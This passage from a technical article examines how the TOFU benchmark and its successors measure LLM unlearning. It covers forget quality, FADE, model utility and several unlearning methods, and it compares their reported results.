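Given TOFU's stated goal, it is defensible that the pretrained model fails the test, since it doesn't behave like a model trained on the retain set. But this means a low forget quality is not evidence that a model still remembers anything. Remaining knowledge pushes the truth ratios below those of the retain-only model, while overshooting pushes them above. The p-value doesn't distinguish these cases, so one has to check the direction of the gap separately.

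### A model that still recites the answers

Cho and colleagues found the opposite failure. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and applied gradient ascent to the 1% forget set. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on the logarithmic scale, but the model still recited the answers word for word, including that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

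The researchers then repeated the calculation using the original answers instead of the paraphrases as the reference, and the score dropped to −31.05. The unlearned model gave the paraphrases about the same probabilities as the retain-only model did, but it still gave the original sentences very high probabilities. Forget quality also dropped with the original wording when they unlearned 10% of the data.

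(The paper describes these scores as base-10 logarithms. With 40 questions, though, even two lists that don't overlap at all give −22.7, so −31.05 must be on some other scale, perhaps natural logarithms.)

TOFU avoids the trained wording because finetuning inflates its probability. That is a good reason to test paraphrases, but the trained wording should be tested too. A person who asks a company to delete their data would hardly be satisfied with a model that repeats the original sentence about them. Probability and ROUGE on the forget set would detect this repetition, but forget quality includes neither.

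Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the improvement to −5.03 implies successful unlearning. That score is still far below the threshold of −1.3, and even if it is a natural logarithm the p-value is only 0.007, so the test did reject this model. The apparent progress was misleading, which is a danger mainly for papers that rank failed methods by their log scores.

### FADE

Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), does without reference answers. Both models generate answers to the same question q, and each model then scores the other's answers. With p_R for the probability under the retain-only model and p_U for that under the unlearned model,

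FADE = average of log(p_R(x|q) / p_U(x|q)) over answers x from the retain-only model
+ average of log(p_U(x|q) / p_R(x|q)) over answers x from the unlearned model

A FADE of zero means the two models give every answer the same probability, and FADE has no upper limit. Cho and colleagues estimate the averages from 100 sampled answers per question. Their realistic target is the FADE between retain-only models trained with three different seeds.

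One of their examples asks for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. A retain-only model was not trained on the answer, and its most likely response is "a professional videographer", with a log-probability of −1.2, or about 30%. The same response has log-probabilities of −2.8 and −6.4 under two retain-only models with other seeds. Under a model unlearned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer refusals, the log-probability is −14.4, or less than one in a million, so this response adds 13.2 to the first average. For the second average, the DPO model's most likely response is "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." Its log-probability is −9.9 under the DPO model and −72 under the retain-only model, so it adds 62.1.

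None of the five methods tested came close to the target on any of the three forget sets. DPO and a related method levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and Gradient Difference moved further away the longer they ran. The conflict with forget quality was sharpest for the inverted hinge loss (IHL), which lowers the probability of each correct token relative to the most likely alternative. On the 10% forget set, IHL had nearly perfect forget quality and good model utility, but when asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the model repeated the word "the". Its truth ratios on TOFU's prepared sentences had the right distribution, but its own answer was nothing like the retain-only model's guesses.

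FADE does detect this, and it fits the definition of unlearning more closely than a test on six prepared sentences per question. But it is no easier to apply outside a benchmark, because it also needs a retain-only model to compare against, and several such models to set the target.

Forget quality also treats every departure from the retain-only model alike. Cho and colleagues report that some unlearning methods moved the finetuned model further from the retain-only model. By this measure, a model that retains all the facts it was meant to forget can be closer to the goal than one that refuses to answer or produces nonsense, even though someone worried about leaks would prefer the second model.

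Cho and colleagues, writing about image generators, argue that the difference is still worth caring about. A model that produces styleless images only when asked for Van Gogh reveals what its developers tried to remove. A language model that refuses to discuss just 20 authors would do the same. This matters if the deletion request is itself sensitive, but much less if the only aim is to keep the model from disclosing the facts.

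## Model utility, and reading the two scores together

Forget quality uses only the questions about forgotten authors, so a method could score well on it while destroying the rest of the model's knowledge. TOFU therefore has a second score, model utility, which combines probability, ROUGE-L recall and the truth ratio on three sets of questions the model should still answer: the retain set, real authors and world facts. The truth ratio is converted to max(0, 1 − R) so that higher is better for all nine numbers.

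### Nine scores and a harmonic mean

Maini and colleagues combine the nine scores with a harmonic mean, which is nine divided by the sum of the reciprocals:

utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" uses the harmonic mean to calculate model utility because an arithmetic mean can stay high even when one of the nine scores is very low. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the arithmetic mean is still 0.72. The harmonic mean is nine divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The eight good scores add 1.25 each to that sum and the bad one adds 20, so utility is 9/30, or 0.30. If any score is zero, utility is zero.

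Maini and colleagues expected strong models to score close to 1, but intact models score well below that. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports all nine scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the finetuned model and two unlearned ones on the 5% split. One was unlearned with SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answers in a controlled way, and the other with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text.

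| Data set | Measure | Finetuned | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | Probability | 0.991 | 0.830 | 0.000 |
| Retain set | ROUGE | 0.995 | 0.668 | 0.038 |
| Retain set | Truth ratio | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.275 |
| Real authors | Probability | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.202 |
| Real authors | ROUGE | 0.949 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| Real authors | Truth ratio | 0.514 | 0.634 | 0.516 |
| World facts | Probability | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.185 |
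| World facts | ROUGE | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.005 |
| World facts | Truth ratio | 0.625 | 0.720 | 0.449 |
| **Model utility** | | **0.637** | **0.653** | **0.000** |

The finetuned model reproduces the retained answers almost perfectly, but its utility is only 0.637 because the multiple-choice probabilities and the truth ratios lower the score.

SimNPO's ROUGE on the retained authors fell by a third, yet its utility is higher than the finetuned model's. Utility is a harmonic mean, so it is most sensitive to the lowest scores. For the finetuned model, a small rise in the probability score on real authors (0.409) adds about six times as much to utility as an equal rise in ROUGE on the retain set (0.995). SimNPO improved several of the low scores, which outweighed the damage to the high ones. Utility is therefore good at detecting a collapse in a score, but it can miss substantial damage to the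 retained authors, who are the most at risk.

Block and colleagues consider utility unreliable for this reason and prefer the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores alone. On that measure SimNPO scores 0.786, compared with 0.948 for the finetuned model, which seems a fairer description. But repeating the question's wording can raise a ROUGE score, and the measure also favors their own method, T3-Unlearning, which scores 0.900 on it and 0.612 on utility.

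T3-Unlearning leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each step it flattens the model's probabilities for the next token, then multiplies them by a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the retained data. The flattening cuts the probability of retained answers from 0.991 to 0.415. ROUGE hardly changes, because it scores text made of the most probable tokens, and those usually stay the same. Chatbots often sample answers at random instead, so their users could well notice the difference.

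### The plane and the first baselines

Maini and colleagues plot forget quality on the vertical axis against model utility on the horizontal axis. The finetuned model starts at the bottom right, with high utility and almost no forget quality, and the retain-only model is at the top right. A good unlearning method would move the finetuned model straight up.

The TOFU paper tests four unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. The simplest is plain gradient ascent. Gradient difference also keeps training on retained examples, while KL minimisation penalises departures from the finetuned model's predictions on those examples. Preference optimisation trains the model to give stock "I don't know" replies.

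On the 1% split, forget quality rose with little change in model utility, but it didn't rise far enough. It never exceeded 0.01 for Llama and stayed below 0.001 for Phi, and even ten epochs of unlearning didn't bring any method past 0.05. On the 5% and 10% splits, some models reached a high forget quality but were unusable. Some produced gibberish after only two epochs. When asked about the future plans of the invented author Raven Marais, a Llama model unlearned with KL minimisation began its answer "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

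Results also depended on when training stopped. With Preference optimisation and Gradient Difference, utility first fell sharply while forget quality rose, and then both changes partly reversed. Maini and colleagues attributed this to the design of the two methods, which is meant to balance a loss on forgotten data against one on retained data.

The failure on the 1% split depended partly on how aggressively the unlearning was run. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got gradient ascent past the threshold on that split with Llama-2-7B-chat, but utility fell sharply, from 0.63 to 0.33. Forget quality reached 0.165, which is a weak pass because, with 40 questions, it still means a gap of 0.25 between the two curves.

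### Later methods

The best-known successor to these baselines is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It keeps the idea of gradient ascent but eases off as an answer becomes less likely. If r is the probability of a forgotten answer divided by its probability under the finetuned model, the loss is

−(2/β) × log σ(−β log r)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. Differentiating this shows that each step pushes down the answer's log-probability with strength

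w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

For gradient ascent, the strength is always 1. For NPO, it starts at 1 because r is initially 1. If the average token probability in a thirty-token answer then falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely. NPO's strength drops to 0.40 with β at 0.1 and to 0.002 with β at 0.5. At 0.002, the answer has almost no further effect on training.

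As β approaches zero, the strength stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) credit NPO with slowing the collapse that gradient ascent causes. But Li and colleagues' NPO run on the 1% split ended with a forget quality of 0.165 and a utility of only 0.30, slightly worse than gradient ascent. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the finetuned model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token.

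Block and colleagues reran these methods on Llama-3.1-8B and averaged each result over five trials:

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.000 | 0.637 | 0.000 | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.576 | 0.000 | 0.638 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.003 | 0.363 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
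| NPO | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.493 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.653 | 0.536 | 0.662 |
| T3-Unlearning | 0.914 | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.612 |

Judged by TOFU's own two scores, unlearning methods have made real progress. SimNPO and T3-Unlearning reach an average forget quality above 0.05 on both the 5% and 10% splits, with little or no loss of model utility. None of the 2024 baselines did this on any split. NPO does it on the 5% split but loses more utility on the 10% split.

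Block and colleagues tuned every method for forget quality first, so the table shows the scores each can reach when its developer has a retain-only model to tune against. An average p-value of 0.185 may include trials that failed, and the difference between 0.793 and 0.914 means little because high p-values can't be used to rank models.

Another drawback of T3-Unlearning, despite its lead, is that it keeps the original weights, so anyone who has them can remove the classifier and get the finetuned model back. This matters less if the company only lets people use the model through its own servers.

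### Models that break only where nobody measures

One objection to forget quality is that a broken model can pass by matching the retain-only model's truth ratios. Maini and colleagues reply that such a model will have low utility.

Block and colleagues' results support this. On the 5% split, RMU passes comfortably with a forget quality of 0.532 but has a utility of 0.000. The truth ratio on real authors would not have revealed this failure, because RMU scores 0.516 there, practically the same as the finetuned model's 0.514, although its generated answers have a ROUGE of zero. Utility is zero because all three ROUGE scores and the probability of the retained answers are at or near zero, which is a good argument for including several measures.

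Reading the two scores together can miss a model that gives broken output only on questions about the forgotten authors, because model utility leaves out the forget set. An IHL model, for example, answered a question about a forgotten author by repeating "the", yet scored well on both forget quality and model utility.

Later work therefore added a fluency score on the forget set. Dorna and colleagues run a gibberish classifier on the model's answers to forget-set questions, and take the harmonic mean of its score and model utility. This should catch answers that just repeat "the", but it won't catch a stock refusal, which is fluent and just as unlike the retain-only model's answer.

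### Questions about two authors at once

Both scores also rely on the assumption that each question concerns either something forgotten or something retained. Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024, revised 2025) that this assumption makes methods look better than they are. The assumption is common. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

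To test the assumption, they joined pairs of TOFU questions into one prompt. One prompt asks for the names of an author born in Astana in 1952, who is in the forget set, and an author born in Accra in 1953, who is in the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set made up an answer for the first and correctly named Adwoa Ampomah for the second. A model unlearned with preference optimisation refused to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and corrupts them, left the whole prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors.

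For the 10% split, they then gave the models prompts that paired a retained question with a forgotten one, and measured ROUGE on the answer to the retained question. Preference optimisation and ECO did well when the retained question came alone but much worse when it was paired, usually because the model treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent was stable, though its F1 score was lower to begin with.

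The comparison covers three unlearning methods but not the retrained model, so some of the drop could come from asking two questions at once. Gradient ascent's stability is some evidence against that. A similar experiment on WMDP did have a control. Thaker and colleagues replaced a wrong answer in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", and overall accuracy fell by 12% for the original model and by 27% for one unlearned with RMU.

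Gradient ascent's good result may not mean much, since Thaker and colleagues ran it for only one epoch, and a model that has hardly changed will stay stable. The experiment seems to count most against methods that recognise a topic and refuse. Neither of TOFU's scores would reveal this weakness, because every TOFU question is about one author.

Their other TOFU example is a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if the question or the answer contains a forgotten author's full name. It blocked every forget-set question on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% on the 10% split, where it missed one that gave only a surname. It let through every retained question.

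The filter doesn't pass the forget quality test, although this looks like a nearly perfect score for a method that unlearns nothing. It blocks any answer that contains the name, right or wrong, so both kinds have a probability of zero and the truth ratio is undefined. The example is a better argument against papers that measure forgetting only by whether the old answer still appears. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal doesn't match a retrained model. They also recommend more benchmarks that, like TOFU, unlearn finetuning data, because retraining is then practical.

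### Other things called "forget quality"

Some papers use the name "forget quality" for that kind of measure. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) measures forget quality on TOFU by the ROUGE score on the forget set, with a target of zero. Its method scores 0.01, as do several of the baselines. By TOFU's standard, scores this low are a sign of overshooting, since a model that never saw the data scores higher. A reader who compares this score with TOFU's p-value would also get the direction wrong, because a lower ROUGE score is treated as better.

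Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, use the term for a model's inability to recall the targeted information. They replace ROUGE with a language model that judges whether each answer is correct, and they ask each question in many wordings, with and without other questions before it. A fact counts as forgotten only if all the answers are wrong. On their own set of little-known real facts, with 15 paraphrases per question, this method raised the measured accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by 31% before unlearning and by up to 43% afterwards.

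That detects leaks much better than a single question does. It is also a different test, because it doesn't use a retain-only model for comparison and its ideal result is zero. A model that never learned a fact gets about thirty chances to guess it, and one correct guess counts as remembering. Singh and colleagues reduce the risk of lucky guesses by avoiding questions with only two possible answers.

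*CLEAR*, the version of TOFU with pictures, stays closer to the original, since it replaces only the p-value and keeps the retain-only model.

### A ranking of eight methods

Dorna and colleagues keep model utility but replace forget quality in their ranking. They unlearned the 10% split from Llama-3.2-1B with eight methods, allowed 27 tuning runs for each, and gave every method three scores.

The memorisation score is higher when the model knows less about the forget set. It is the harmonic mean of four measures, including a version of the truth ratio, after each is subtracted from 1. The utility score combines model utility with fluency, scaled so that the finetuned model gets 1.

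The privacy score uses membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's confidence whether it was trained on a given text. Dorna and colleagues used TOFU's original prompts to generate new questions about other invented authors, and the attacker has to distinguish these from the forget set. A method scores well if the attacker does about as well against its model as against the retain-only model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three scores.

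| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
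| Gradient Difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

(UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the forgotten tokens marked down. The two methods beginning with "Idk" teach it to say "I don't know".)

SimNPO comes first because its memorisation score almost equals the retain-only model's and its utility is intact. Gradient Difference comes last, even though it forgets the most, because it lowers the probability of the forgotten answers so far that the model responds to them quite differently from answers it has never seen. An attacker can therefore still identify them.

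If the privacy score is left out, Gradient Difference moves from last place to first, with 0.87, and AltPO comes second with 0.76. Dorna and colleagues point out this sensitivity and don't claim to have found the ideal ranking. Whether to include the privacy score depends on whether the goal of unlearning is to remove as much knowledge as possible or to produce a model that resembles one never trained on the data.

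The overall score mixes the two aims, which is why the retain-only model, the standard of success, scores only 0.58. A method could score higher by forgetting more than the retain-only model, even if it resembled that model less. For example, scores of 0.6 for memorisation, 0.8 for privacy and 0.95 for utility would give 0.76. So although SimNPO's 0.53 is 91% of the retain-only model's score, SimNPO isn't 91% of the way to perfect unlearning, and a future method that scores 0.7 wouldn't necessarily be better than retraining.

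Tuning probably matters as much as the formula. RMU came second, with a utility of 0.61, when Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memorisation and utility. Its utility was zero on both splits when Block and colleagues chose settings by forget quality. The base models differ in size, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a table of unlearning results is hard to interpret without knowing which score the researchers tuned for.
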